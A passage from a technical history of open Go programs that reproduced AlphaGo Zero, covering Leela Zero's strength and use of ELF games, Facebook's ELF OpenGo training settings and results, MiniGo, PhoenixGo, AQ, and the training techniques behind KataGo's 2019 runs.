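The chart exaggerated how much the networks had improved. *LZ's progression* reports that a new 40-block network won 69 percent of its games against the network from ten promotions earlier, a lead of about 140 points. Ten promotions at 35 points or more each should have added at least 350 points, enough to win 88 percent of games. Some of the promoted networks had probably just been lucky in their tests.

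Outside opponents gave a better measure, and the most useful one came from Facebook. In May 2018 Facebook released the code and network of ELF OpenGo, which had beaten Leela Zero by 198 games to 2. Within days someone had converted the network into Leela Zero's format. The converted network did so badly in its first match on the server that the organisers cancelled the match and looked for a fault in the conversion. Once the network worked properly, the project had a much stronger player than its own, and it added games made with ELF networks to its training data.

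The share of these games is unclear, but they considerably change what can be concluded from Leela Zero's strength. Until May 2018, that strength came from the rules of Go and self-play on volunteers' machines. After that, part of it came from games that benefited from Facebook's far larger supply of graphics processors. The networks from before ELF are therefore better evidence of what a few hundred volunteers can do unaided.

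ELF also gave the project a target. In the *Leela Zero progress thread*, a user reported that a second ELF network had won 18 of 20 games against Leela Zero's network 160 in equal time. Someone then trained a 40-block network on a mix of ELF and Leela Zero games that played about as well as the second ELF network. The project did not promote it at first, because it ran at half the speed of a 20-block network, but used its games, along with ELF's, to speed up progress in the 20-block series. In a later test reported in *LZ's progression*, ELF's second network led Leela Zero's network 213 by only 19 games to 18, with ELF given twice as many visits to make up for the difference in speed.

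### When it became superhuman

No formal match shows when Leela Zero became superhuman. In January 2018 an older version of its network held a 4-dan amateur rank on the Fox server after more than 200 games against people. By the spring Leela Zero had beaten Chinese professionals on another server, Yike Weiqi, including national champions, according to the newspaper Shine. But Yike didn't publish an overall record, as Tencent did for Fine Art, so the share of games Leela Zero won is unknown. Shine also reported that the program still made very amateurish mistakes. In late April it finished third in a tournament for Go programs in Fuzhou.

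On 24 May Pascutto said he was sure that Leela Zero had surpassed humans, and that it already beat strong professionals on a home computer. He was in a good position to judge, but he offered no match record. Leela Zero's heavy loss to ELF that month neither supports nor refutes his claim, because a program can be much weaker than another program and still be stronger than every human.

The stronger argument that Leela Zero became superhuman relies on a comparison with ELF. Facebook's first ELF network won all its announced games against leading Korean professionals. The second was probably at least as strong, and if so, a Leela Zero network that matched it was also superhuman. Leela Zero's 40-block network matched it before the project moved to that size, and so before the end of 2018. Leela Zero was therefore probably superhuman by the middle of 2018 and almost certainly by the end of the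 year, 9 to 14 months after the AlphaGo Zero paper. The evidence for the later date is indirect, and Leela Zero had help from ELF by then.

Even then, Leela Zero had trouble with ladders, which people learn to follow in their first weeks of play. In a ladder, one player repeatedly threatens to capture a group that runs diagonally across the board, and the outcome depends on whether a distant stone stands in its path. Earlier versions of AlphaGo received information about ladders as input, but AlphaGo Zero did not, and neither did Leela Zero, which followed the AlphaGo Zero paper. One user in the progress thread thought that Leela Zero was mostly superhuman, but that ladders still sometimes ruined games even for the 40-block networks. Another pointed out that Pascutto could have added the ladder inputs at any time and had chosen not to.

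### The end of the project, and the move to chess

The program's last release, version 0.17, came out on 4 April 2019. Pascutto's notes, *Leela Zero 0.17 + AutoGTP v18*, list mainly changes that made the program faster, such as sending positions to the graphics card in batches. The program also began to take account of how reliably good each move looked, whereas before it had simply chosen the move with the most visits, as DeepMind had done. The volunteers carried on with the same software until the server closed on 15 February 2021. The project's website now directs visitors to SAI and to KataGo, which had its own volunteer run by the time the server closed.

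Pascutto put the project's networks and training data in the public domain, and other programmers used them to build tools for studying games. He told Shine that DeepMind had given Go players only a few games to study, and that he had made everything open so that others could carry on the work.

In early 2018 Gary Linscott, a developer of Stockfish, adapted Leela Zero's code to play chess. The new program, Leela Chess Zero, also trained on volunteers' machines. Its blog reported 500 or 600 contributors at the peak and about 150 in the autumn of 2018, when the machines still produced some 600,000 games a day. Two contributors, one or both with as many as 100 data-center processors, had at times added 1 or 2 million games a day, more than everyone else together.

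Leela Chess Zero needed longer than Leela Zero to reach the top, because strong chess programs already existed and chess rewards exact calculation more than Go does. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's page *Leela Chess Zero*, the program first entered a major computer tournament in April 2018, and in a later season of the same event it won the third, second and first divisions in turn between November 2018 and February 2019.

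## ELF OpenGo, Facebook's open reimplementation, 2018 and 2019

Unlike Pascutto's volunteers, Facebook's AI research group had enough graphics processors to run DeepMind's method at roughly its original scale. It started work on ELF OpenGo early in 2018 and released the code and a trained network on 2 May. Tian and Zitnick (2018) reported in the announcement, *Facebook Open Sources ELF OpenGo*, that the program had won all 14 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals.

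The group built ELF OpenGo on ELF, a framework it had already developed for training programs on games. The code that handled the rules of Go came from DarkForest, the Facebook program that had lost to Kobayashi Koichi in 2016.

Facebook trained two networks. The first, a prototype from April 2018, played the professionals and provides almost all the evidence from human opponents. The group changed the code while training it, so nobody can repeat the run. Facebook then trained a final network from scratch and documented the process, and almost everything known about the training comes from that network.

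### How Facebook trained the final network

The final 20x256 network started from random weights. About 2,000 Nvidia V100 graphics processors played the self-play games at 1,600 playouts a move, and eight more in a single machine trained the network. In about 16 days, the run produced about 20 million games and 1.5 million training batches of 2,048 positions. Tian and colleagues cut the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, by a factor of ten after 500,000 batches and again after a million.

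Most of the engineering went into keeping the self-play processors busy. A graphics processor is efficient only when it evaluates many positions at once, but a tree search produces only a few at a time because each playout depends on the earlier ones. Facebook therefore ran 32 games on each processor, with eight search threads per game. Up to 256 positions could be waiting for evaluation, and the team capped each batch at 128. Throughput grew almost in proportion to batch size up to 16 positions, and more slowly from 16 to 128. The team also used 16-bit arithmetic to save time.

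With these measures, one processor made about one move a second, or 1,600 playouts, while DeepMind reported 2.5 moves a second for AlphaGo Zero. Pascutto's card evaluated 172 positions a second with a 40-block network in batches of eight, so it might have reached about 340 with 20 blocks. Facebook got more than four times that rate from a newer card and larger batches. The rate also fits the size of the run. At one move a second, 2,000 processors would make about 2.8 billion moves in 16 days, or 140 for each of the 20 million games, which is plausible for a program that resigns lost positions.

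Running 32 games on one processor slowed each game to about one move every half minute. A game took about an hour, while the training machine finished a new network every 10 to 15 minutes. Facebook first followed AlphaGo Zero's procedure, in which the machines drop their unfinished games whenever a new network passes its test. It then switched to AlphaZero's, in which a game continues with the newest network, even if several networks play parts of it. The switch raised self-play throughput more than fivefold. Mixing networks within a game did little harm, and the replay buffer already held games from more than 25 networks.

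To compare the two procedures, the team trained a small 5x64 network with each for 12 hours, and the AlphaZero version won 100 games to 0. The experiment mainly shows how much computing time AlphaGo Zero's procedure wastes when a large cluster has to wait for test results. Leela Zero also tested its networks, but its volunteers' machines could keep playing with the current network during the tests, so testing probably wasted much less computing time.

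Facebook used only eight processors for training. More would not have helped, because the speed at which a group can generate games limits how fast it can train. Facebook's run produced about 13 games per training batch. When the team let this ratio fall well below 10, training suffered, probably because the network saw the same games too often and memorised them. AlphaZero had 30 games per batch and AlphaGo Zero only 7, but AlphaZero's batches were twice as large as the other two projects', so the number of positions drawn per game is a fairer comparison. It was about 155 for Facebook, 135 for AlphaZero and nearly 300 for AlphaGo Zero.

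### The games against professionals and Leela Zero

After the release, the prototype's record against the Korean professionals grew to 20–0. It won five games each against Kim Ji-seok, Shin Jin-seo, Park Yeonghun and Choi Cheolhan, then ranked 3rd, 5th, 23rd and 30th in the world. The program ran on a single V100 and took 50 seconds a move, enough for about 80,000 playouts, and it did not think during its opponents' turns. The humans had no time limit. Most games lasted three to four hours, and the longest over six. Facebook paid the players and offered them a significant bonus for winning.

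These conditions address most of the doubts about Fine Art's record, which came from quick games on Tencent's own server with little at stake. A program with an 86 percent chance of winning each game would win 20 in a row only about one time in 20, so the prototype's true win rate against these players was probably higher, which would put its lead above 300 Elo points. Its estimate of its winning chances dropped sharply in some games, partly because it misjudged ladders, but the professionals could not keep the advantage.

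*Reproducing AlphaZero with ELF*, the slides of a talk by Tian, also reports a 27–0 record against Taiwanese professionals, with the program using only 2,000 playouts a move, which takes it little more than a second. The slides omit the players' names and how long the humans could think, so the 20 Korean games remain the better evidence.

Facebook first announced that it had beaten Leela Zero 200–0, but the Leela Zero team pointed out that their program had been getting less time than intended. Facebook reran the games with 50 seconds a move for both sides and got the 198–2 result that the post now gives. A longer match ended 980–18, a lead of about 700 Elo points over Leela Zero's 15x192 network of 25 April. Some of this lead probably came from speed, since Facebook's program was far better suited to a V100 graphics card. Leela Zero did not send positions to the graphics card in batches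 until its last release a year later.

The final network never played a published match against professionals, but its games against the prototype are strong evidence that it is superhuman. It matched the prototype after roughly a million training batches and won about 60 percent of games against it at the end of the run. Tian and colleagues estimated that it took nine days to become superhuman.

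They also describe the final network as about 150 Elo points stronger than the prototype, which would mean winning 70 percent of games, not 60. Both figures can be right because Facebook did not release the last network of the run. It compared many networks and picked one from after 1.29 million batches. Successive networks varied a lot in strength, so the best one could well be stronger than the last, although picking the winner of many comparisons also tends to favor a network with lucky results.

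### The settings DeepMind left open

Facebook tested two of the settings missing from DeepMind's papers, the exploration constant and the virtual loss. It explained its choices for the size of the game buffer and the move temperature in training.

c_PUCT is the weight on the exploration bonus. If it is too low, the search concentrates on one move too early, and if it is too high, the search spreads over many moves without exploring any of them deeply. The earlier example of three moves after 100 playouts shows the size of the effect.

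| c_PUCT | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Next playout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.149 | 0.063 | 0.204 | C |
| 1.5 | 0.247 | 0.230 | 0.253 | C, narrowly |
| 5.0 | 0.590 | 0.813 | 0.422 | B |

At 0.5 the search stays with C, which has the best average so far. At 5.0 it goes to B, the move with the worst average, because B has had few visits relative to its probability. Facebook did a shortened training run with each of these three values, and 1.5 gave the strongest network. The test was coarse, with one run per value, and all three networks were still far weaker than the prototype at the end. Still, it shows that a group copying the 5 from DeepMind's 2016 paper could have lost a lot of strength. MiniGo's developers saw no real difference between 0.8 and 2.0 in their own open reproduction, according to their log, *Results*, so the exact value may not matter much within that range.

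Virtual loss steers parallel threads toward different moves. With a virtual loss of 1, each thread temporarily records one false loss for every move on its path, then replaces it with the real value when the network's evaluation arrives. In the example, C has 30 visits and an average of 0.18. When one thread chooses C, C's average drops to 0.142 and its score to 0.213, so the next thread chooses A. Facebook tested different virtual loss values by playing the prototype against a copy of itself that used 1.

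| Virtual loss | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games won against a virtual loss of 1 | 22% | 37% | 49% | 50% | 32% | 36% | 30% |

Threads tend to search the same moves when the penalty is too small and are pushed into weak moves when it is too large. Penalties from 0.5 to 1 worked equally well. The results for 2, 3 and 5 do not change steadily as the penalty grows, so they probably contain some noise.

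A small game buffer makes the training games too alike, and the network memorises them, while a large one keeps games played by outdated networks. Facebook used a buffer of 500,000 games, the same size as AlphaGo Zero's, and reported that a large buffer worked well, but it did not publish a comparison of sizes. It also delayed the start of training until a minimum number of games had arrived, because otherwise the network often overfitted to the first few.

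The move temperature controls how strongly the program favors the most visited move. At a temperature of 1, it picks moves at random in proportion to their visits, and at 0 it always plays the most visited move. AlphaGo Zero used 1 for the first 30 moves of a self-play game, for variety, and 0 after that. Its paper was unclear about whether the policy targets in training also switched to a temperature of 0. If they did, the target in the example would change from 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30 to 1, 0 and 0, and the network would learn nothing about the second-best move. Facebook kept the temperature at 1 for all training targets. MiniGo's developers tried a compromise, raising the shares to the eighth power, which would give A 98 percent, but they later leaned towards the unmodified shares too.

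Judging by MiniGo's log, another setting mattered more than any of these. The selection formula needs an average value for each move, and an unvisited move has none. In DeepMind's paper, that value starts at 0 on a scale from −1 to +1. When a player is losing, with averages around −0.2, every untried move looks better than the moves already examined, so the search tries nearly all of them. If the player is winning, untried moves look worse, and the search hardly leaves its first choice.

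MiniGo's developers had therefore started untried moves at the average value of the position. In September 2018 they tested a starting value of 0, but stopped after three days, when the program was resigning too many games it could have won. They later learned from a forum of Leela Chess Zero users that AlphaGo Zero had counted untried moves as losses, with a value of −1. Switching to −1 made their networks much stronger, and MiniGo could read ladders consistently for the first time.

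The selection formula shows why the search goes deeper. In the example, the position's average is 0.10 and the best score is about 0.25. After T playouts, an unvisited move with a probability of 1 percent has a bonus of 0.015 × √T. If the move starts at 0.10, it gets its first playout after about 100 playouts. If it starts at −1, that takes about 7,000, assuming the best score stays the same. The search uses the saved playouts to follow the main lines further.

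DeepMind eventually published some of the missing numbers. In December 2018 one of its engineers copied the settings from the *Science* article's pseudocode into a chess forum thread, *Alphazero news* (2018). They include a buffer of one million games and an exploration constant that starts at 1.25, both of which Facebook's paper still listed as unspecified two months later. The settings would have come too late for Facebook's final network, which Tian's timeline seems to place in October. The 1.25 is also not directly comparable with Facebook's 1.5, because the constant's effect depends on the scale a program uses for its values and because DeepMind's constant rises as the search grows. Facebook did not test a rising constant.

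### Swings in strength, and ladders

Facebook's network grew stronger overall during training, but its strength swung widely from one saved version to the next, even against weak opponents. The team expected lowering the learning rate to reduce these swings, but it did not. Ratings based on games between neighbouring versions largely hid the swings, so the team also calculated ratings from a tournament among all the versions it compared. Those ratings showed a clear loss of strength between 300,000 and 400,000 batches.

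The swings make small experiments hard to interpret, since a difference between two runs may only reflect when each one stopped. Tian and colleagues judged from the win rates against the prototype that 250,000 batches at each learning rate, half of what they used, could have given similar strength. Extending the run to 2 million batches at a still lower learning rate brought almost no gain and made training unstable. Tian thought the networks had become so similar by then that the buffer filled with near-identical games.

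Early on, the network overestimated White's chances, so Black resigned too soon, and White's wins filled the buffer and reinforced the error. Facebook fixed this by drawing equal numbers of Black and White wins for training. Other mistakes were harder to notice because a program can keep improving despite them, so improvement doesn't show that the code is correct. At one point the team accidentally gave the policy part of the loss 1/362 of its intended weight, and the program still reached an amateur dan level before its progress nearly stopped. MiniGo's first run also improved quickly, even though its developers had set up the network's normalisation entirely wrong.

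Ladders remained a weakness throughout. Facebook tested the network during training on 100 ladder positions from games the prototype had played on CGOS, an online server for Go programs. Its play on them usually improved while the learning rate stayed fixed, worsened after each cut in the rate, and then recovered. It still made mistakes late in the run, and searching 6,400 playouts instead of 1,600 generally helped but did not eliminate them.

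A ladder can run for 30 moves or more, and usually only one line of play is right. Facebook AI Research (2019) explained that this is difficult because a search that picks the correct move 90 percent of the time at each step follows all 30 steps correctly only 4 percent of the time. A human sees the pattern and jumps to the end, while the network seems to learn each additional length of ladder separately. According to Tian, the program is strong anyway because it plays other moves to avoid such positions.

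The network kept getting stronger after its agreement with professionals' moves levelled off at about 46 percent, which happened after 125,000 batches, less than a tenth of the way through training. It learned moves 61 to 120 about as fast as moves 121 to 180, and the opening only slightly later. The team had expected it to learn the endgame first and then work backwards, since the result comes only at the end of the game.

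### What more playouts are worth

Tian and colleagues had the final network play itself with twice as many playouts on one side, at levels from 800 to 25,600 a move. With the extra playouts, White won 80 to 90 percent of games and Black 55 to 75 percent. The average is about 75 percent, or roughly 190 Elo points, and a similar test between the prototype and the final network gave about 200. The gap between the colors is probably due to the 7.5-point komi, which seems to favor White at this level of play. Black's gain shrank to almost nothing at the highest playout counts.

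A program's strength therefore depends heavily on the hardware it plays on, as well as on its training. In the Korean games the prototype used about 50 times the 1,600 playouts that Facebook used in most of its tests. Those five to six doublings could be worth as much as 1,000 rating points, although the real gain is lower because returns shrink for Black. The Taiwanese games suggest that the prototype did not need the extra playouts to beat professionals.

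### What Facebook released

In February 2019 Facebook published the final network, its 20 million self-play games and 1,500 intermediate networks. Facebook AI Research acknowledged that most researchers could not afford to repeat the run even with the code. The published games let them skip self-play, the most expensive part, and Leela Zero's volunteers had already benefited in the same way from games played by the prototype. An official of the Korea Baduk Association, Korea's professional Go body, said that almost every competitive professional in the country was analysing games with ELF OpenGo.

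### MiniGo, PhoenixGo and AQ

MiniGo was one of three smaller open projects that started from DeepMind's papers at around the same time. Go enthusiasts built it with computing resources from Google but no connection to DeepMind. According to the project page, Minigo, the project aims for readable code and does not try to be the strongest program. It began in November 2017 on a 9 by 9 board with about 1,000 CPU cores, and its runs on the full board stalled repeatedly over the following months. In July 2018 it got about 600 of Google's TPUs and played 14 million games in two weeks. The resulting network won all its games against friendly professionals but lost to the best network Leela Zero had before it began using ELF games. MiniGo got past that network only with the change to the value of untried moves. *Minigo* (2019) reports that the final program played evenly with Leela Zero and ELF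 OpenGo after ten days of training on 800 TPUs.

PhoenixGo came from Tencent, like Fine Art, but from a different team. A few engineers who worked on machine translation for WeChat built it in their spare time and generated its games on thousands of idle WeChat servers, according to BestHub's *How PhoenixGo Turned AlphaGo Zero into a Champion AI Using Cloud Resources*. By the end of April 2018, it had won more than 200 games in a row on Fox Go. Its opponents were a mix of professionals, programs and amateurs, so the streak is hard to compare with Fine Art's record. It also won that month's tournament in Fuzhou, where it beat both Fine Art and Leela Zero, as *Spatial Average Pooling for Computer Go* notes. On 11 May, nine days after Facebook's release, 李 and 路 (2018) reported in *微信团队开源围棋AI技术PhoenixGo,复现AlphaGo Zero论文* that the team had put the program on GitHub. The release contained the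 playing engine and the trained network.

The Japanese programmer Yu Yamaguchi wrote AQ alone and had published it by September 2017, a month before the AlphaGo Zero paper. It placed fourth in the 2017 UEC Cup and reached the last eight of the first World AI Go Open, according to alphaville (2017) in *new computer go*. AQ's project page claims that it plays at the level of top players, and lists a CGOS rating of 3,952 and a test machine with a single consumer graphics card, but reports no match against professionals. Yamaguchi later developed the program with the Japanese company GLOBIS as GLOBIS-AQZ, with support from a national research institute and the Nihon Ki-in, Japan's main professional Go association.

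## KataGo in 2019, and how it learned from fewer than 30 GPUs

Facebook used about 2,000 graphics processors to train its final ELF network. In June 2019 David Wu trained a slightly stronger network in 19 days on at most 28. KataGo had begun as a personal project. In a post on Jane Street's blog, Wu explained that AlphaGo and AlphaZero had inspired him to experiment with Go networks outside work. He soon had many ideas that he could test only in a real self-play run, which takes a very large amount of computation. Jane Street helped him carry out two such runs in 2019. (Volunteers joined in later, in a public run that KataGo's training site dates from 28 November 2020.)

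Like AlphaZero, KataGo starts from random play and uses no human games. Self-play games take a lot of computation, and the network learns little from each one. Most of Wu's changes address this problem by getting more training data from the same number of playouts and more information from each game.

### The February run

The first run took about a week in February 2019 and produced 2.5 million games. It started with 16 Nvidia V100 processors playing games, and Wu later raised this to 24 and then 32. Two more processors played test matches between networks, one trained the current network, and another sometimes trained the next one. Each self-play processor ran about 200 games at once, compared with 32 in Facebook's run. Running more games kept the batches full even when the network was small.

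The network grew in stages, as Leela Zero's had, from 6x96 to 10x128 to 15x192. By the same rough estimate as for Leela Zero's networks, the first network needed a tenth as much computation per evaluation as the last. The Leela Zero project had struggled to decide when a larger network was worth the extra computation. Wu trained each larger network alongside the smaller one, on the same games, until it was good enough to take over self-play, so self-play never used a large network that was still weak.

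Wu measured progress by playing KataGo's networks against a series of Leela Zero networks, at 800 visits per move. The ratings in this table come from about 50,000 games and have an arbitrary zero. The last column is Wu's estimate of the level of play on good hardware.

| Games played so far | Share of the run's self-play computation | Rating | Estimated level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 2% | −260 | Strong club player |
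| 1.0 million | 8% | 206 | Top amateur |
| 1.4 million | 24% | 534 | Professional |
| 2.5 million | 100% | 767 | Strong professional or better |

The first million games took 8 percent of the computation and brought the program to the level of a top amateur. The last three-quarters of the computation added only 233 points, partly because each evaluation by then required more computation and partly because progress was slowing.

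By the end of training, KataGo was almost as strong as Leela Zero's network 130, which was rated 774. In a further 500 games at 6,400 visits a move, KataGo won 226, or 45 percent. Leela Zero's developers told Wu that they had started training on ELF games at around network 132, so network 130 had learned from the volunteers' own games.

### The June run, and what changed in the paper

Wu fixed some major bugs, made minor optimizations and started again from random weights. According to a later post on Jane Street's blog, the second run passed the first one's final strength in just over three days, on slightly less hardware. The changes had more than halved the time needed to reach that level. KataGo's first run was another case of a program improving for a long time despite serious mistakes in its code, which Facebook's and MiniGo's developers had also seen.

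The second run lasted 19 days and added a fourth stage, a 20x256 network, the same size as Facebook's. Wu then rewrote the paper around this run, so the paper's first and final versions make quite different claims.

| | First version, early 2019 | Final version, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of run | About a week | 19 days |
| V100 processors | 19 at the start, about 35 at the end | At most 28 |
| Self-play games | 2.5 million | 4.2 million |
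| Final network | 15x192 | 20x256 |
| Main opponent | Leela Zero's network 130 | ELF OpenGo's final network |
| Result | Won 45% of 500 games | Won 60 to 64% in three matches of 400 games |
| Claimed strength | Strong professional, possibly just superhuman | Above ELF OpenGo |
| Claimed saving in computation | About 5 times against Leela Zero | About 50 times against ELF, 10 times against Leela Zero |

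The first version also claimed that KataGo reached moderate to strong amateur levels with 30 to 100 times less computation. Wu qualified this in the final version because bugs had slowed the first 10 to 15 percent of Leela Zero's run, which made KataGo's early lead look larger.

In the first version, Wu warned that his techniques might stop helping in a longer run, for example because the extra prediction targets might take up capacity that the network needed for playing well. The June run removed much of this doubt, at least up to ELF's level. It does not show that every technique still helped at the end, because Wu only tested them separately early in training.

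### Playout cap randomization

In AlphaGo Zero's method, every move of a self-play game gets the same number of playouts, which has to serve two conflicting purposes. One is training the policy output, which learns from the search at each move and needs fairly long searches. With few playouts, a search hardly departs from the network's first guess except to avoid blunders, so the network learns little from it. Experiments by a Leela Zero contributor suggested that the best number for policy training was between the high hundreds and the low thousands.

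Training the value output takes more games because each game supplies only one result, but the quality of the moves matters less. DeepMind had trained the first AlphaGo's value network on games that its policy network played without search, and the value network was still good enough to help beat professionals.

Wu's solution was to vary the number of playouts at random. On a quarter of moves, KataGo does a full search of N playouts, and it records only these moves for training. On the others, it does a fast search of n playouts, with the random noise and forced exploration switched off so that it plays as well as it can. The average cost of a move is

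$$\bar{N} = pN + (1-p)n$$

where p is the share of full searches. With p = 0.25, N = 600 and n = 100, the average is 225 playouts. Compared with a program that always uses 600, KataGo plays 2.7 times as many games for the same computation, which gives the value output 2.7 times as many results. It still does two-thirds as many full searches, because the fast ones take up only a third of the playouts. Wu raised both numbers during the February run, to 1,200 and 200 by the end.

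To measure the benefit, he ran shorter training runs of about two days with various components removed. In place of randomization, he tried fixed caps of 100, 150, 200, 250 and 600 playouts. Randomization beat all of them, and the best fixed cap needed 1.37 times as much computation to reach the same strength. In the first version of the paper, he had tried only caps of 200 and 600 and described the loss from removing randomization as massive. Comparing against the best of five caps is fairer to the older method and gives a smaller, more believable gain.

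### Forced playouts and policy target pruning

Self-play adds random noise to help the search find good moves that the network undervalues. But if the first playout or two of such a move return low values, the ordinary selection formula stops choosing it, and the search never reaches the follow-up that makes the move work.

KataGo therefore guarantees each move that the search has tried a minimum number of playouts:

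$$n_{\text{forced}}(m) = \sqrt{k \times P(m) \times T}$$

P(m) is the move's probability after the noise, T is the total number of playouts so far, and k is 2. Whenever a move from the search's starting position has fewer playouts than this minimum, the program selects it immediately. Because of the square root, the move's guaranteed share of playouts shrinks as the search gets longer.

Most noise moves are bad, though, and without a correction the network would learn to recommend the bad moves that the search was forced to examine. So after the search, KataGo prunes the training target. It subtracts up to the forced number of playouts from every move except the most-visited one, as long as the move's selection score stays below that of the most-visited move. It then removes any move left with only one playout.

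In another example, a search divides 600 playouts among three moves, with a c_PUCT of 1.5 as before. The noise has raised the probability of move D, which looks poor, to 4 percent.

| Move | P | Playouts | V | Selection score | Playouts after pruning | Share of target before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 460 | 0.10 | 0.148 | 460 | 76.7% | 77.2% |
| B | 0.36 | 133 | 0.05 | 0.149 | 133 | 22.2% | 22.3% |
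| D | 0.04 | 7 | −0.30 | −0.116 | 3 | 1.2% | 0.5% |

The forced minimum for D is √(2 × 0.04 × 600), or 6.9, so D gets seven playouts. Its average value remains at −0.30, far below the others. KataGo then removes as many of the seven as it can without raising D's score above A's, which is 0.148. With three playouts, D's score would be −0.30 + 1.5 × 0.04 × 24.5 ÷ 4, or 0.067, and with two it would be 0.190. So KataGo removes four playouts and keeps three, about the number that the ordinary formula would have given D anyway. It removes none from B, whose score already matches A's.

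Suppose instead that the fifth playout finds a strong continuation and D's average rises to 0.12. At seven playouts its score would be 0.30, about twice A's, so the ordinary formula would keep choosing D until the scores evened out. Pruning would then remove almost none of D's playouts, since taking them away would lift its score above the reference move's. The target therefore keeps the playouts of a move that turns out to be strong, while most of those spent on moves that turn out to be weak are removed.

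Without forced playouts and pruning, training took 1.25 times as much computation. This was the smallest effect that Wu measured, but unlike AlphaZero's method, this one also lets the program explore widely without training the network to play the moves it explores.

### Global pooling

A convolutional layer calculates each intersection's new values from the intersections right next to it, so information travels across the board one step per layer. KataGo's first layer reaches two steps and each block adds two more. In the 6x96 network, a stone can therefore affect the calculation only up to 14 steps away, and the board is 18 steps across. Larger networks can reach the far side, but the information still has to pass through many layers.

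Some decisions in Go depend on the whole board. In a ko, for instance, the two players could take turns capturing a single stone forever, so the rules forbid an immediate recapture. A player who wants to recapture first makes a threat elsewhere, hopes the opponent answers it, and then retakes the stone. A move that looks pointless in one corner may therefore be right because of a ko in another.

Wu's solution was to summarise the whole board at a few places in the network. In two or three of the blocks, the network takes some of its channels and calculates the mean and the maximum of each over all intersections. It then adds a weighted combination of these to every intersection in the other channels:

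$$x'_j = x_j + d_j + \sum_i \left( a_{ij}\,\text{mean}_i + b_{ij}\,\frac{w - 14}{10}\,\text{mean}_i + c_{ij}\,\text{max}_i \right)$$

Here x_j is the value in channel j at any intersection, i runs over the summarised channels, and w is the width of the board. Training sets the weights a, b, c and d. The formula includes w because KataGo plays on boards from 9 to 19 lines wide, and 14 is the middle of that range. One channel might, for example, respond strongly wherever there is a ko. Its maximum would then make the presence of a ko available at every intersection after a single layer. The policy output uses the same structure.

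Wu had worked on global pooling since December 2017 in GoNN, which SAI's copy of KataGo's project page describes as KataGo's forerunner. Researchers on image recognition had found similar benefits from adding global context. Removing global pooling made training take 1.60 times as much computation. This had little effect at the start of training but a growing effect later. In the February experiments, the network without pooling learned faster at first. Wu suspected that the whole-board view doesn't matter while play is still weak, and that its value might keep increasing beyond the two days he tested.

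### Predicting the opponent's reply

KataGo's policy output predicts the result of the search for the current move. Wu added a second prediction, for the opponent's next turn, with its own term in the loss function:

$$-0.15 \sum_m \pi_{\text{opp}}(m) \log \hat{\pi}_{\text{opp}}(m)$$

π_opp is the search's distribution over moves on the following turn, and the version with the hat is the network's guess. The weight of 0.15 keeps this target much less important than the main one. The program ignores the prediction when it plays, so its only purpose is to shape what the network learns.

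The idea came from DarkForest, Facebook's earlier Go program. Tian and Zhu (2015), in *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*, trained a network on human games to predict the next two or three moves instead of one. They wanted it to focus on plans rather than the immediate move, and to get more feedback from each position. Its accuracy at predicting the next move hardly changed, but its win rate against the open-source program Pachi rose by 10 to 15 percentage points. Each extra move predicted brought a smaller gain, and Wu tried only one extra move.

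In the first version of his paper, Wu called the benefit of this target very small, but in later tests a network without it needed 1.30 times as much computation. Tian was also first author on the ELF OpenGo paper, so Facebook's team knew the technique well. They left it out because they were reproducing AlphaZero, which did not use it.

### Predicting who owns each point

The most useful technique addresses the shortage of game results. In the February run, KataGo recorded about 64 positions per game, all sharing a single win or loss.

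Go offers more information than this, because the winner is the player with more of the board. At the end of a game, each of the 361 intersections belongs to Black or White, so Wu trained the network to predict the owner of every one. The loss for a position is

$$-w_o \sum_{l} \left[ \frac{1+o(l)}{2} \log \frac{1+\hat{o}(l)}{2} + \frac{1-o(l)}{2} \log \frac{1-\hat{o}(l)}{2} \right]$$

where o(l) is 1 if the player to move ends up owning intersection l and −1 if the opponent does, and ô(l) is the prediction. The weight w_o is 1.5 divided by the number of intersections.

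Suppose the network gives the player to move a 70 percent chance of winning, and the player loses because the opponent captures a large group. The network had given the player a 90 percent chance of owning each of the 20 intersections in and around the group. It had correctly predicted the owner of each of the other 341 with 98 percent confidence. Each of the 20 wrong predictions adds −log 0.1, or 2.30, to the ownership loss, and each of the others adds 0.02. The 20 intersections, 6 percent of the board, account for 87 percent of the ownership loss.

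From the result alone, the network would learn only that 70 percent was too high. It would need many similar games to determine whether the cause was the captured group, an overvalued corner or a later blunder. The ownership loss directs the correction at the stones the network had wrongly predicted were safe. Its total weight is small. In this example it adds 0.22 to the loss, while the wrong prediction of the winner adds 1.81.

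Wu was surprised that this kept helping beyond beginner level, since a network that plays decently must already have learned that winning means owning more of the board. He gave the example of a captured group as an intuition, without formal evidence. His general rule is that if an outcome is a sum or combination of smaller events, a network should learn faster when it also has to predict those events.

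KataGo also predicts the final margin in points, as a probability for each possible margin. Two loss terms train this prediction:

$$-0.02 \sum_x p(x) \log \hat{p}(x) \;+\; 0.02 \sum_x \Big( \sum_{y<x} \big(p(y) - \hat{p}(y)\big) \Big)^2$$

p(x) is 1 for the actual margin and 0 for all others. The first term rewards only the probability that the network gave to the exact margin, so a guess that is 2 points off scores as badly as one that is 50 points off. The second compares running totals. If the network put all its probability 2 points away from the actual margin, the sum in the second term would be 2, and at 50 points it would be 50. The first term rewards precision and the second pulls the network towards roughly the right margin.

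Earlier Go programs had used similar targets. Tian and Zhu found that predicting the final territory made DarkForest learn faster. *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* describes a network for CGI, the Taiwanese program that beat Fine Art in a preliminary round in 2017. It combined an earlier network that predicted each point's owner with a value network that had 41 outputs, one for each komi from −12.5 to 27.5. If Black finishes 7 points ahead on the board, every output for a komi below 7 learns a win and every other output learns a loss. CGI with the combined network won 67.6 percent of its games against a version with an ordinary value network. The 41 win rates are in effect a running total of the probabilities of the possible margins, so Wu's second term trains a similar quantity.

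CGI's developers had trained their network on a fixed set of self-play games, generated by a policy network first trained on human games. Wu used the targets in AlphaZero's training loop, where new networks keep generating new games. Like CGI's developers, he had to prevent resignations in the training games, because a game that ends early leaves the ownership of some of the board unsettled. When one side's estimated chance of winning had been below 5 percent for five turns, KataGo instead used fewer playouts and gave those positions less weight in training.

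Without the ownership and margin targets, training took 1.65 times as much computation, the largest slowdown in Wu's tests.

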